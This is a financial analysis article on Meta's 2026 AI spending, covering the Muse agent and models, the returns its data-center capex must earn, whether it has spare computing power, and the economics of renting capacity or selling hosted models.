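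Meta released Muse Wonder and a stronger version, Muse Wonder Full, on 12 October. It trained both at Prometheus, a gigawatt-scale data center, according to Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026), so they are among the first products of the new building program. Artificial Analysis, an independent AI testing company, gave Muse Wonder Full a score of 56 on its Intelligence Index. That tied it with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53 and behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58, according to Chen's *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (2026). OpenAI released a newer Astra in November, so the comparison is already out of date.

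Still, Meta had begun rebuilding its AI work only 14 months earlier, and the score makes it hard to argue that the computing power used for training was wasted. Good models of its own could also save Meta money by replacing some of the outside models whose fees have raised its costs.

### How little Muse can be earning

Most people will use Muse for free. Meta plans to take a commission from merchants when the agent buys something, and to sell subscriptions to businesses and heavy users. Shopping is the most common use so far. More than a quarter of users have used the agent for something related to shopping, and the average order is over $200.

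Meta hasn't said how many orders there are or what commission it charges, so its earnings from them can only be estimated roughly. If 2.5 million people each placed one $200 order a month and Meta kept 5%, it would earn $300 million a year. With five times as many orders, it would earn $1.5 billion, still less than it would get from a 1% increase in advertising revenue.

Meta also sells several subscriptions. Meta One, launched around July, adds tools and AI features to Meta's apps. Subscribers to Muse Code, a programming tool, can use Muse Wonder Full, and Muse subscribers will be the first to get Muse Wonder in the agent. When Zuckerberg reported on accounts and shopping in October, he did not give the number of paying subscribers.

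Meta's apps brought in $1.1 billion from sources other than advertising in the third quarter, 59% more than a year before. That was 1.7% of total revenue, and it is a rough upper limit on what these products earned. Most of it came from subscriptions and from businesses that pay to send messages on WhatsApp. Muse was available for only three weeks of the quarter, so the fourth quarter will be a better test.

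Zuckerberg expects Muse eventually to bring in more revenue per user than Meta's apps do, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* (Bell, 2026). The apps already earn hundreds of dollars a year from the average American user. *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta promised at launch to keep conversations with the agent away from advertising, so Muse would have to surpass the apps without the company's usual source of income. But in October Zuckerberg said that users could choose to connect Muse to Meta's other services, which would help personalize the content and ads they see there.

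### From "very technical" to a tenfold gain

In April an analyst asked Zuckerberg what he was watching to make sure Meta would earn a healthy return over the next 12 to 24 months. "That's a very technical question," he replied, according to *Meta just bumped its 2026 capex forecast* (Gerut, 2026). He said he was checking whether Meta was on track to build leading models and products, and that its formula had always been to get a product to billions of people first and make money from it afterward. He didn't think Meta had a very precise plan for how each product would grow.

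Meta built Facebook and Instagram by attracting users first and waiting for revenue. It could afford to wait because another user of a social network costs very little to serve. But every task that someone gives to Muse uses computing power, so a free AI agent could lose more money as more people use it.

By October, Zuckerberg was saying that running Muse took a great deal of computing power, but that Meta expected to make it more than ten times as efficient within a year. If it kept improving quickly after that, Muse could become highly profitable within a few years. One way to make a model more efficient is distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a large one. Zuckerberg said that a smaller model with the abilities of Muse Wonder would come out soon.

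A tenfold gain would let Meta serve 100 million people like today's users with the computing power that 10 million need now. Zuckerberg wants to serve billions, and Meta is building capacity for more than one billion over the next few years. To serve a billion, it would still need ten times the computing power Muse uses today, or more if people gave their agents harder work. The aim also concerns only costs. According to 东方财富网's summary, the October discussion suggested that the AI business might begin to contribute revenue in 2027, with large-scale sales further off.

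### What one year of capex has to earn

It is possible to work out roughly how much the spending must bring in. Suppose Meta spends $140 billion in 2026, the midpoint of its forecast, and wants a return of 10% a year before tax. To keep the sum simple, assume that everything it buys starts earning immediately, earns the same amount each year for six years and is then worthless. The calculation is the same as for the repayments on a loan:

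Required yearly earnings = capex × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Here r is the required return and n is the number of years the assets last. With r at 0.10 and n at 6, Meta must earn $32.1 billion a year more than it would have earned without the purchases, after paying for electricity, staff and other running costs. Subtracting $23.3 billion of annual depreciation leaves $8.8 billion of extra operating profit.

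The other rows change the asset life or the required return. Amounts are in billions of dollars a year.

| Asset life | Required return | Earnings before depreciation | Depreciation | Extra operating profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 10% | 32.1 | 23.3 | 8.8 |
| 4 years | 10% | 44.2 | 35.0 | 9.2 |
| 10 years | 10% | 22.8 | 14.0 | 8.8 |
| 6 years | 5% | 27.6 | 23.3 | 4.3 |
| 6 years | 15% | 37.0 | 23.3 | 13.7 |
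| Two-thirds servers (5.5 years), one-third buildings (30 years) | 10% | 27.8 | 18.5 | 9.3 |

Asset life hardly affects the operating profit Meta needs each year, but it greatly affects the earnings Meta needs before depreciation. If the chips are obsolete after four years, those annual earnings have to be almost twice as high as they would be if the chips lasted ten.

Excluding the legal and severance charges, Meta's operating profit in the first nine months of 2026 was about $9.6 billion higher than a year earlier. That is $12.8 billion at an annual rate, well above the required $8.8 billion. But more than half of the increase came in the first quarter. Over the next two quarters, the increase was equivalent to $8.5 billion a year, slightly below the requirement.

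The comparison also makes Meta look better than it should because most of the depreciation on its 2026 purchases hasn't begun. Earnings before depreciation are a safer comparison. If depreciation was $2 billion a quarter higher than a year earlier throughout the nine months, as it was in the second quarter, those earnings were growing by about $21 billion a year. Meta needs $32.1 billion from the 2026 purchases, so growth would have to be about 50% faster, and all of it would have to come from the new equipment.

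Much of this year's growth probably owes more to the $72.2 billion Meta spent in 2025 than to this year's spending. On the same assumptions, the 2025 purchases had to earn $16.6 billion a year to meet the 10% target, or about four-fifths of the current growth. Whether they have done so depends on whether Meta's recent growth came mostly from AI and the machines behind it or from users, the economy and additional ad slots.

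Two of the simplifications affect the required extra earnings of $32.1 billion a year in opposite ways. Some new servers replace old ones and only need to maintain existing revenue. If $20 billion of the $140 billion went on replacements, the extra earnings required would fall to $27.6 billion a year. But a data center can take years to build, and if everything began earning a year late, Meta would need $35.4 billion a year.

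Advertising could conceivably cover the cost of one year of purchases like 2026's. If running costs took 30 cents of each additional dollar, ad revenue would have to be $46 billion a year higher than without the 2026 purchases, a difference equal to about 18% of current ad revenue. Muse alone would need 214 million users to cover the same cost, assuming $300 of revenue per user and half of that spent on running the agent. If capex reaches $210 billion in 2027, as analysts expected in July, that year's purchases would have to earn a further $48 billion a year.

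## Why Meta might have computing power to spare

Meta's executives describe a shortage of computing power, and in December 2026 the company was negotiating to rent more. Meta has never said it has computing power sitting idle, but a company can want more chips overall and still have some left over for a while. Of the likely causes of any spare capacity, only weak use of Meta's own AI products would give it a strong reason to cut spending. Meta doesn't publish the figures that would show which cause applies.

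### How a growing company ends up with spare machines

Companies add data center capacity in large blocks, while their need for it grows more gradually. In *Meta Compute* (2026), Eliahou Ontiveros, Kan and Brookhart of SemiAnalysis, a chip and data center research firm, estimate that Meta has 2.5 gigawatts of capacity under construction at its two largest campuses alone.

A company can have spare computing power even if it forecasts its needs perfectly, because data centers add capacity in large steps while its needs grow gradually. If a company's needs grow by 100 megawatts a month and a 1,000-megawatt data center opens just as its older ones fill up, the new one will take ten months to fill, and on average half of it will be idle during that time. Real sites open one building at a time, which makes the surplus smaller. A surplus of this kind would not change Meta's future orders, and Meta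 would want to rent the machines out for months rather than years.

Training causes shorter gaps. A developer may use tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months to train one model, then need fewer while its researchers study the result and prepare the next one. Zuckerberg told analysts in July that a substantial amount of Meta's compute went to training, so even a modest lull could free many machines. But developers usually fill these gaps with experiments, and few customers would build a product on chips that might become unavailable when the next training run starts. Training lulls are therefore a poor basis for a cloud business, and they give Meta no reason to spend less.

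The spare chips could also be too old for the largest new models, which run best on the latest hardware. Older GPUs can still rank ads or run smaller models. On the July call, Doug Anmuth, an analyst at JP Morgan, asked why Meta was buying capacity from others while companies were offering to buy some of its own. He suggested that the reason might be timing, or that training and inference (running a finished model) suited different chips. Zuckerberg answered that there was "nowhere near enough compute for all the demand" and didn't say which chips the offers were for. If the offers were mostly for older chips, Meta would keep buying new ones at full speed. It might also have to admit that its servers become commercially obsolete in less than the five and a half years over which it depreciates some of them.

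Low usage of Meta's AI products would be more serious. The machines Meta has bought or ordered to run assistants and agents would sit idle unless its advertising business could use them. Meta would then have good reason to order fewer chips.

Finally, Meta may have bought more than it expected to need because it knew it could sell the rest. Zuckerberg had been describing something similar for months before Bloomberg's report.

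### What Zuckerberg said about overbuilding

On Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), Zuckerberg said he wanted to "aggressively front-load building capacity" so that Meta would be ready if superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, came early. He accepted that Meta might build too much. It could then use the extra capacity to improve recommendations and ads, an area he called "compute-starved", or sell to outsiders, who were asking almost every week for computing power or API access to models. In the worst case, Meta would have "prebuilt for a couple of years". It would take some losses and depreciation, and slow new construction until it needed all the capacity it had.

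At the shareholder meeting on 27 May 2026, someone asked Zuckerberg whether Meta would compete with Amazon and Microsoft in the cloud. "It's definitely on the table," he replied, according to *Mark Zuckerberg Just Revealed Meta’s “Break In Case of Emergency” AI Plan* (Phillips, 2026). He said companies were still approaching Meta almost every week, and added that they were offering more than Meta had paid. He also said Meta was confident enough to keep building partly because it could sell the excess if it overbuilt.

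A standard ordering problem, which economists call the newsvendor problem, helps to show how much difference resale makes. Suppose a unit of computing power costs Meta $100 a year and earns $150 if Meta uses it. Each unit that Meta is short costs it $50 in lost profit. Each unit too many costs it $100 if the machine stands idle. Meta has to order before it knows how much it will need, and the most profitable order on average leaves it with a surplus this often:

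Chance of a surplus = cost of being short ÷ (cost of being short + cost of having too much)

If spare machines sit idle, that chance is 50 ÷ 150, or 33%. If Meta can rent out a spare unit for $80, an extra one costs only $20, and the chance rises to 50 ÷ 70, or 71%. On these numbers, a company that can resell should expect to have machines left over about seven times out of ten, even if its forecast was sound. If tenants will pay $100 or more, an extra unit can't lose money, and Meta should buy until it runs out of chips, electricity, funding or tenants.

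The main weakness of renting out spare computing power as a fallback is that Meta has to guess the rent in advance. If people everywhere use AI less than expected, the companies that might rent from Meta will have spare machines too, and rents will fall just when Meta needs the income. The fallback is worth much more if Meta's products lose to better ones from Anthropic or OpenAI, because those companies would then need more computing power.

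In July, Zuckerberg said that a cloud business made sense. By then he was describing selling compute as an ordinary business opportunity, no longer as a remedy for overbuilding. On that month's earnings call, he said Meta had many offers for its compute at a significant premium. But he said it would be foolish to sell all of it for a short-term profit, because he expected much higher margins from selling AI models and agents that run on it.

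On this view, Meta could start a rental business even if all its machines were in use. Suppose the least valuable job on its machines earns $1.10 for every dollar the machines cost, and an outside company offers $1.50. Meta gains by stopping the job and renting the machines out. This is more likely in a shortage than in a glut, because a shortage pushes up what outside companies offer.

Nobody outside Meta can check the offers, because Meta has published no names, amounts or terms. There was at least one serious customer, though. Constantin (2026) reported on 17 July, in *Anthropic is in early talks to lease $10 billion in compute*, that Anthropic was discussing a lease with Meta.

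### The case that Meta's own AI fell short

In *Meta money grab is a plea to investors*, Hoffman (2026) asked what had changed since October 2025, when Zuckerberg said the ads and apps business could profitably use much more compute than it was getting. At worst, Hoffman wrote, the plan suggested Meta couldn't find anything better to do with its chips and that its AI efforts might be struggling. *The Meta Crack*, a newsletter post by a trader betting against technology shares, went further and called the plan a tacit admission that Meta's AI ambitions had flopped. It compared Meta to SpaceX, which was renting machines to competitors of its own chatbot, Grok.

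Meta's position at the start of July gave this reading some support. The Muse agent was still two months away, and fees for other companies' AI models were becoming one of the main causes of Meta's rising costs. Its staff evidently wanted a lot of AI, and Meta's own models weren't meeting all of that demand.

A struggling AI lab only partly explains why Meta might have computing power to spare. In October 2025 Zuckerberg said the core business would use any surplus, which should have left little for outsiders. He may have exaggerated how much the ad systems could use, or the spare chips may not have suited those systems.

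Alternatively, outsiders may have begun to offer more for computing power than Meta's ad systems could earn with it. By May 2026 Anthropic had agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, whose firm follows hundreds of GPU rental contracts a year, had never seen one this large that either side could end at such short notice. They argued that Meta, focused on building superintelligence, had probably given too little thought to renting out computing power until SpaceX showed what customers would pay. If so, Zuckerberg could have been right about the ad business in October and still have had good reason to consider renting in July.

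Hoffman's comparison also leaves out that Zuckerberg had mentioned selling compute on that same October call. Hoffman attributed the change to investors losing patience. Meta's shares had fallen 14% in 2026 before the Bloomberg report, while those of Alphabet and Amazon, which already had large cloud businesses, had risen. Meta could have explored a cloud business to reassure its shareholders even if it had no idle chips.

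Dave Sekera, a market strategist, said in Morningstar's *What Meta's Potential Pivot May Signal About AI Spending* (2026) that some investors saw the plan as a temporary sale of capacity that Meta would later need, while others saw it as a sign that the industry already had too much. Sekera leaned toward the first view and expected Meta to use the capacity itself over the next couple of years, but he didn't cite any figures on how heavily Meta was using its machines.

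Weak demand has become a less convincing explanation since July, because Muse has gained users quickly and needs a lot of computing power. But demand for computing power need not rise as fast as the number of users. If efficiency improves tenfold, as Zuckerberg expects, five times as many people could use Muse in the same way with half the computing power. Meta could therefore have spare machines in 2027 even if Muse succeeds, if the company had planned for less efficient software.

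### The case that Meta will keep buying

In an analysis published the day after the Bloomberg report, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues rejected the talk of overcapacity and called the sell-off in shares of neoclouds such as CoreWeave unjustified. They predicted that Meta's purchases would accelerate. By their count, Meta had contracted for over 5 gigawatts in the first half of 2026 from cloud providers and companies that lease out data center space, not counting what it was building for itself. That was at least half of the nearly 10 gigawatts it had signed for since early 2024.

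They expected Meta to use its computing power in four ways:

- to train and run its own models, which would take most of the added capacity;
- to make the systems that recommend ads more than ten times as complex;
- to run Anthropic's Claude models on its own machines, for its staff at first and perhaps later for customers;
- to rent large amounts of capacity to a few customers at high prices, on contracts that it could cancel within 90 days.

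If one of these fails, Meta can move the machines to another, so it can keep ordering without knowing which will succeed. Li said similarly in July that having several ways to use or sell capacity would help fund the building program and preserve flexibility.

This argument doesn't depend on Meta's own AI succeeding, because SemiAnalysis expects the rental business to grow very quickly if Meta Superintelligence Labs fails. Hoffman's worst case and SemiAnalysis's forecast could therefore both come true, with Meta's models disappointing while its purchases keep rising. SemiAnalysis's forecast would fail if demand fell among the companies that might rent Meta's machines.

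The firm produced the 5-gigawatt estimate itself and sells the underlying data to subscribers. But Meta's reported commitments are consistent with it. Phillips put Meta's new contractual commitments at $107 billion in a single quarter, more than Meta spent on capex in all of 2025. Li said in April that Meta had continued to underestimate its compute needs even while adding capacity quickly.

These are among the outside contracts reported in 2026:

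| Reported | Supplier | Size | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Google Cloud | Billions of dollars over several years | Signed |
| June | Crusoe | About 1.6 gigawatts | Signed |
| December | Crux AI | About 375 megawatts, tens of billions of dollars | Under negotiation |
| December | Google Cloud | Possibly tens of billions of dollars | Under negotiation |

The Crusoe contracts cover sites in Childress, Texas, and Warrenton, Missouri (Stan, 2026, *Meta signs new AI computing deals with data-centre firm Crusoe*). Bloomberg reported them less than two weeks before its story about renting out capacity. Their 1.6 gigawatts would be nearly a third of SemiAnalysis's total for the half-year.

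Meta kept adding capacity in the second half of 2026. On 28 July it announced a venture with the investment company BlackRock to develop a 1-gigawatt data center in El Paso, Texas. On 2 December Bloomberg reported that Meta was close to a deal with Crux AI, a venture between the investment firm Blackstone and Alphabet. *Meta Nears Deal to Lease 375MW of Google TPUs* (Faisal, 2026) describes a five-year lease of tensor processing units, or TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs. Meta would take three-quarters of the 500 megawatts that Crux plans to rent out in 2027.

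In *AI算力需求持续火爆！Meta据称接近达成两笔大单 价值均达数百亿美元* (2026), the Chinese news service 财联社 took the two December deals as proof that AI computing power was still in short supply. It added that Crux had asked its banks for a larger loan because demand was higher than expected. Five months after the Bloomberg report, it described Meta as still exploring a cloud business.

### Can Meta have a surplus and keep signing contracts?

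A company can have spare computing power and still sign a contract for more. Data centers take a year or more to build, so a contract for an unfinished site reflects what Meta expects to need when the site opens. In June 2026 Meta could have had idle machines, expected to fill them by winter, and signed with Crusoe for the growth after that. The Crusoe deals are good evidence that Meta didn't expect a lasting surplus, but weak evidence about how busy its machines were that summer.

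If Meta signs the Crux lease, the deal will be harder to reconcile with a lasting surplus, because the chips are due in 2027 and Meta would have to pay for them for five years. A company that expected its existing machines to stay idle would normally use those first. But TPUs may run some of Meta's models more cheaply than its own chips do, and Meta may want the extra capacity so it can rent out more.

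If Meta is buying computing power to resell, its contracts are weak evidence of how much it needs itself. SemiAnalysis argues that at prices like SpaceX's, Meta could pay a neocloud its usual profit margin and still make money renting out the machines. The same gigawatt could then appear in Crusoe's order book as a contract with Meta and in Meta's as a contract with Anthropic, so adding the two together would count Anthropic's demand twice.

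The capacity Meta might rent out is small compared with what it is buying. SemiAnalysis uses 200 megawatts as an example, which is 4% of the 5 gigawatts in its count for the first half of 2026 and little more than half of the proposed Crux lease. Meta could rent out that much and still be one of the world's largest net buyers of computing power.

The contracts could still delay a surplus and make it more expensive. If demand disappoints, Meta can leave one of its own new buildings empty and avoid the cost of any servers it hasn't ordered. But it owes rent on a five-year chip lease whether it uses the chips or not. Slowing construction, which Zuckerberg offered in October 2025 as the remedy for the worst case, wouldn't reduce that rent.

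Renting the machines out on SpaceX's terms would only partly protect Meta. Either side can end such a contract within 90 days, so Meta could take the chips back if its researchers needed them. But the customer could also leave, and Meta would still owe years of rent on machines that nobody was paying to use.

### The figures that Meta keeps to itself

The most useful missing number is utilization, the share of Meta's computing power in use at a given time. Li came closest to describing it in July, when she told analysts that Meta had many profitable uses for more compute. According to Meta's corrected transcript, she also said the company was "supply constrained". On the call she said "demand" instead of "supply", but the rest of her answer makes clear that she meant supply.

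Even a utilization figure of 95% wouldn't show that Meta needs all its chips. Engineers with free access to chips can always find another experiment to run, and that work may earn less than the chips cost. Investors would also need to know how much compute goes to ads, Muse and training, and what an additional chip earns in each. SemiAnalysis estimates the split for its subscribers, but Meta doesn't report it.

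Several details of the outside contracts are also private, including when most of the capacity arrives and whether Meta may sublet it. Meta has not disclosed which generation of chips it might rent out, so it is unclear whether it would be offering its best machines or getting rid of old ones.

If Meta signs a large contract to rent out computing power, the contract's length and cancellation terms will provide some of the missing evidence. A lease that Meta could cancel within months would be consistent with renting out part of a new data center until Meta needs all of it, or with profiting from a temporary shortage. A five-year lease of its newest chips, with no right to take them back, would make it much harder to argue that Meta expected to need them itself.

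## What renting out computing power could earn

Meta would gain from renting out an idle data center at almost any price. Building a new one to rent out is much riskier, because the rent would have to cover roughly $50 billion of construction and equipment per gigawatt. By early December 2026, Meta was selling access to its AI models and had set up a business to serve large companies, but it had not announced a customer for raw computing power.

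### Renting out machines or selling the use of a model

Companies that rent raw computing capacity need engineers who can keep thousands of chips working together, so most are AI developers or other cloud companies. Almost any company with a programmer can use hosted models.

Meta already has most of what it needs to serve one large tenant. Its technicians replace failed parts every day, and it would only need to send one invoice a month. Meta would have to negotiate the contract and keep the tenant's machines securely separate from its own. Serving thousands of smaller tenants, as Amazon does, would also require a sales force, round-the-clock support, security certifications, and software for storage and databases.

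To sell hosted models, Meta has to count each customer's tokens, catch fraud and protect the data customers send. It also needs a model that customers prefer to those from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

The two products also differ in who pays for idle machines. A tenant who reserves 10,000 GPUs for a year pays for all of them, even if its engineers leave half unused. A customer for hosted models pays only for the tokens it uses, so Meta bears the cost of idle machines when demand falls overnight or a model is unpopular.

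Suppose a GPU costs Meta $3 an hour to own and run. If a tenant reserves it for $4 an hour, Meta earns $1 every hour. If Meta runs its own model on the GPU instead, and customers pay $10 for each hour that it is busy, Meta breaks even when the GPU is busy 30% of the time. Above 40%, Meta earns more by running its own model than by renting the GPU out. At 70% it makes $4 an hour, and at 25% it loses 50 cents an hour.

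Reported margins show a similar gap. The Information reported in October 2025 that Oracle had kept about 14 cents of each dollar from renting out servers with Nvidia chips, after direct costs. Two months later it reported that OpenAI was keeping about 70 cents of each dollar from paying users, after the cost of running its models for them. These figures are old, and they aren't strictly comparable because OpenAI's leaves out the cost of training its models, which a company that only rents out servers doesn't have.

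Zuckerberg told analysts on Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) that training is a large fixed expense, so once Meta has a leading model, it wants as many paying customers for it as possible. Each additional customer adds only the cost of running the model.

Meta plans to take even more of the risk on some products. In July Zuckerberg said he expected businesses to pay for many of its AI agents only when the agents achieved results, as advertisers do. Meta could then auction its computing power to the businesses that valued it most. But if an agent ran for an hour and sold nothing, Meta would bear the cost of the computing power it used.

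### Money already spent and money still to spend

A sunk cost is one that a company can't recover whatever it does next, so it shouldn't affect the company's decision.

Suppose Meta has an idle one-gigawatt data center that cost $50 billion to build, costs $2 billion a year to run and will be worthless in five years. A tenant offers $5 billion a year. Over five years Meta would collect $15 billion after running costs, $35 billion less than it spent on building. It should still accept, because otherwise it would lose the whole $50 billion. But it should not build a second data center for the same rent, because it would lose another $35 billion.

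Meta's willingness to rent out machines therefore shows only that it expects the rent to exceed both the running cost and what Meta could earn by using them itself. That can be true whether computing power is scarce or plentiful, so it proves neither ZeroHedge's view that the boom is cracking nor the view of Meta's supporters that the next data center will be profitable.

Zuckerberg's remark that outsiders offer a premium over what Meta paid is more informative, since it suggests that the rent would cover more than running costs. But he was comparing the offers with past prices, and components became more expensive in 2026, so a rent that comfortably covers servers bought in 2025 may not cover the same servers bought today. The value of the premium also depends on how long the tenant would commit to paying it, which Meta hasn't disclosed.

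A company can finish a data center building and secure electricity for it before ordering the chips. The building is then a sunk cost, but the company can still decide not to buy the chips. On the July call, Meta described a plan of this kind for 2028 and later.

### A worked example for one gigawatt

Large signed contracts can provide a realistic rent for the example. In September 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had agreed to pay Oracle $300 billion over about five years for 4.5 gigawatts of capacity, or about $13.3 billion per gigawatt a year. That November the data center company IREN announced that Microsoft would pay it $9.7 billion over five years to use chips in buildings with 200 megawatts of capacity, or $9.7 billion per gigawatt a year.

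The other assumptions are:

- **Building cost:** $50 billion, of which $35 billion is for chips, servers and networks and $15 billion for the building and its power equipment. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, put the total at $50 billion to $60 billion in August 2025.
- **Share of time rented:** 90%.
- **Running cost:** $2 billion a year for electricity, repairs, staff, insurance and local taxes.
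- **Yearly fall in price:** none under a fixed five-year contract, or 15% if Meta has to find new tenants each year.
- **Discount rate:** 10%, so that $1.10 received a year from now counts as $1 today.
- **Value after five years:** nothing for the chips and $10 billion for the building.

The present value of a new site, meaning what it is worth today after subtracting the cost of building it, is:

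Present value = −C + Σ [u × R × (1 − d)^(t−1) − K] ÷ (1 + r)^t + S ÷ (1 + r)^5

Here C is the building cost, R the first year's rent, u the share of time rented, d the yearly fall in price, K the running cost, r the discount rate, and S the building's final value. The sum covers years one to five.

At the rent OpenAI agreed to pay Oracle, Meta would collect $12 billion a year and keep $10 billion after running costs. Five annual payments of $10 billion are worth $37.9 billion today, which is the full value of renting out an existing site. For a new site, Meta has to subtract the $50 billion cost and can add $6.2 billion for the building's remaining value, which leaves a loss of $5.9 billion.

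The table shows the results, in billions of dollars, for other rents. The last three columns give the gain or loss compared with leaving an existing site idle, leaving a finished building empty, and not building at all.

| First-year rent | Later rent | Existing site | Building ready, chips still to buy | New site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.7 | Same | 25.5 | −9.5 | −18.3 |
| 13.3 | Same | 37.9 | 2.9 | −5.9 |
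| 13.3 | Falls 15% a year | 27.2 | −7.8 | −16.6 |
| 37.7 | 13.3 from the second year | 57.8 | 22.8 | 14.1 |
| 37.7 | Same | 121.0 | 86.0 | 77.2 |

Renting out the existing site pays in every row. With a fixed rent, it pays if the rent is above $2.2 billion a year. The rent would have to be above $12.5 billion a year to justify filling a finished building with new chips, and above $15.1 billion to justify a new site. If the rent is between $2.2 billion and $12.5 billion, Meta should rent out every idle machine it has and buy no more to rent out.

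At $13.3 billion, a new site would make a loss small enough that changing one assumption could eliminate it. Meta would break even if the chips still sold for about $9.5 billion after five years, just over a quarter of the original cost of the chips and other equipment. But a one-year delay between paying for the site and collecting rent would increase the loss by $4 billion, and each extra 10 percentage points of idle time would add $5 billion.

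Oracle and IREN presumably expected to make money from their contracts, so their costs may be lower than the example assumes, or they may expect their chips to keep earning for longer. Companies can also accept a return below 10%. The example is more useful for showing the gap between an existing site and a new one than for predicting any company's profit.

### Is a gigawatt worth $37.7 billion a year?

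Radio Free Mobile, a technology research firm, published the $37.7 billion rent in the table as the yearly income from one gigawatt. It is 2.8 times the rent in OpenAI's contract with Oracle and 3.9 times the rent in Microsoft's contract with IREN.

Radio Free Mobile put the present value of that income at $137 billion, but five equal yearly payments of $37.7 billion, discounted at 10%, are worth about $143 billion. A discount rate of about 11.7% would give $137 billion, as would a rent that fell by 2.3% a year. The 4% discrepancy matters much less than whether a tenant would pay such a rent for five years.

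The $137 billion figure counts only the rent. After running costs and 10% idle time, an existing data center in the example is worth $121 billion, and the gain from building a new one is $77 billion. That is still an enormous profit on $50 billion. If Meta could count on that profit, it should build data centers to rent out as fast as it could get chips and power.

SpaceX's leases are the best evidence for a rent this high. According to Constantin, Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, for its Colossus data centers. Google reportedly pays SpaceX $920 million a month, or about $11 billion a year. Together, the two contracts bring in about $26 billion a year, nearly six times what Meta's apps would earn in a year from everything except advertising at the third-quarter rate.

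Calculating the rent per gigawatt requires knowing how much capacity each customer gets, as well as the monthly payments. Anthropic's payment matches Radio Free Mobile's rate if Anthropic is renting about 0.4 gigawatts, and Google's matches if Google is renting about 0.29. If Anthropic had a full gigawatt, its rent would be only $15 billion per gigawatt, close to the rate in the Oracle contract.

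SpaceX might get much more than Oracle because its machines were already running, while Oracle agreed to supply OpenAI largely from data centers it had yet to build. A developer whose customers are waiting will pay extra to avoid a delay of a year or two. It may also pay extra for the right to leave, and either side can end the Anthropic lease within 90 days.

That right makes the high rent a poor basis for building. At $37.7 billion a year, 90 days' notice guarantees Meta about $9 billion, less than a fifth of the $50 billion cost of a one-gigawatt site. The tenant would have to stay for about 19 months for Meta to recover that cost. In the example, a new site would still be profitable after one year at the high rent and four at OpenAI's rate, but the profit would fall from $77 billion to $14 billion.

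Meta could therefore reasonably expect roughly SpaceX's prices for spare machines that are ready now, and much lower prices for a data center due to open in 2028. Meta needs to earn about $32 billion a year from its 2026 capex to get a 10% return over six years. After running costs, renting out one gigawatt would cover almost all of that at Radio Free Mobile's rate, but less than a third at the rate in OpenAI's contract.

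### The reported lease to Anthropic

Anthropic came closest to becoming the first big customer for Meta's computing power. In July, the two companies were discussing a lease that The New York Times valued at up to $10 billion over two years, with Anthropic paying monthly, according to The News International's *Meta, Anthropic seek $10 billion AI compute lease deal* (2026).

The Russian trade publication ServerNews, citing the same report, added in *Anthropic ведёт переговоры с Meta об аренде её вычислительных мощностей* (2026) that the machines were at a Meta data center in Georgia and that Anthropic had approached Meta in June. Anthropic's approach came before Bloomberg reported Meta's plans, which supports Zuckerberg's account of outside companies asking Meta for capacity.

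A person familiar with the talks confirmed them to CNN but called the reported numbers speculative, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Meta in talks to rent some of its billions in AI infrastructure* (2026). The talks were at an early stage, and both companies declined to comment.

By early December neither company had announced a lease. A lease of the reported size is also very unlikely to have started that summer. Ten billion dollars over two years is $1.25 billion a quarter, but Meta's apps earned only $1.1 billion from everything except advertising in the third quarter. The talks may have failed or may still be going on, or Meta may have signed an unannounced lease for machines that Anthropic will get later.

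The reported price would have been a third of what Anthropic pays SpaceX. At Radio Free Mobile's rate, $5 billion a year would pay for about 130 megawatts. At OpenAI's rate, it would pay for 375 megawatts, as much as Meta was negotiating in December to lease from Crux. Either way, the income would equal about 2% of Meta's annual advertising revenue.

### What Meta was selling by December

Meta moved much faster with hosted models. When it released Muse Spark in April, it offered API access only to selected partners, Quartz (2026) reported. On 9 July it launched a paid API for a new version, Muse Spark 1.1. The first partners included Replit and Cline, which make programming tools, and Box, which stores companies' files.

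Li said that month that Meta was charging a competitive price and was encouraged by the first results. Meta also offered the model to American developers through OpenRouter, a marketplace for many companies' models. OpenRouter lets Meta reach customers without needing a large sales force, but those customers can easily switch to a cheaper or better model, which will limit how much Meta can charge.

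On 28 September Meta launched the Meta Enterprise Platform to sell Muse and its other AI tools to businesses. Meta hired CJ Desai, the chief executive of the database company MongoDB, to run the platform. Dina (2026) reported in *“Next major pillar”: Zuckerberg launches Meta Enterprise Platform* that MongoDB's shares fell by as much as 27%.

| Product | Main customers | Status by early December 2026 |
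|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark API | Software developers | On sale since July |
| Business agents | Businesses that use WhatsApp and Messenger | More than 1 million businesses using them weekly by July |
| Muse Code | Programmers | On sale |
| Meta Enterprise Platform | Companies | Launched in September |
| Raw computing power | AI developers | No customer announced |

Business agents answer customers' questions and complete sales. Li's example was Movida, a Brazilian car rental company whose agent takes bookings on WhatsApp. Over one month, Movida's daily bookings through WhatsApp were 44% higher than a year before, and the agent handled 85% of conversations without human help. Meta chose the example, and some of those customers would probably have booked by phone or on the website otherwise.

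In October Zuckerberg said that Muse Wonder and later models could serve high-margin products such as the API, Muse Code and "other enterprise services". He did not name direct sales of computing power in that list, though he had listed them separately in July and "other enterprise services" might include them. The change fits his view that Meta can earn more from models than from computing power alone.

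Meta hasn't published revenue for any of these products. Its apps' non-advertising revenue was $1.0 billion in the second quarter, before the public API opened, and $1.1 billion in the third. Unless messaging or subscriptions shrank, the API can hardly have brought in more than $200 million in its first quarter, and probably brought in far less. Companies often test a supplier for months before they spend much, so the API's first quarter is weak evidence of how large the business could become.

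### Does Meta have the right customers?

The day after the Bloomberg report, Gioino (2026), in *Meta’s cloud compute dreams*, interviewed Mark Douglas, a skeptic who runs the television advertising company MNTN. Douglas argued that few companies can use raw data center space, and that those wanting something more convenient can already choose among Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Going from billions of app users to perhaps ten data center customers also seemed to him a poor fit for Meta.

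Meta could earn a lot from only a few customers, since one of them can pay $15 billion a year. It would need a handful of negotiators rather than a sales force like Amazon's. But it would depend heavily on each tenant. If Anthropic moved to its own new data centers, Meta might have to find another company able to take hundreds of megawatts at once, and every possible tenant would know when negotiating that the machines were idle.

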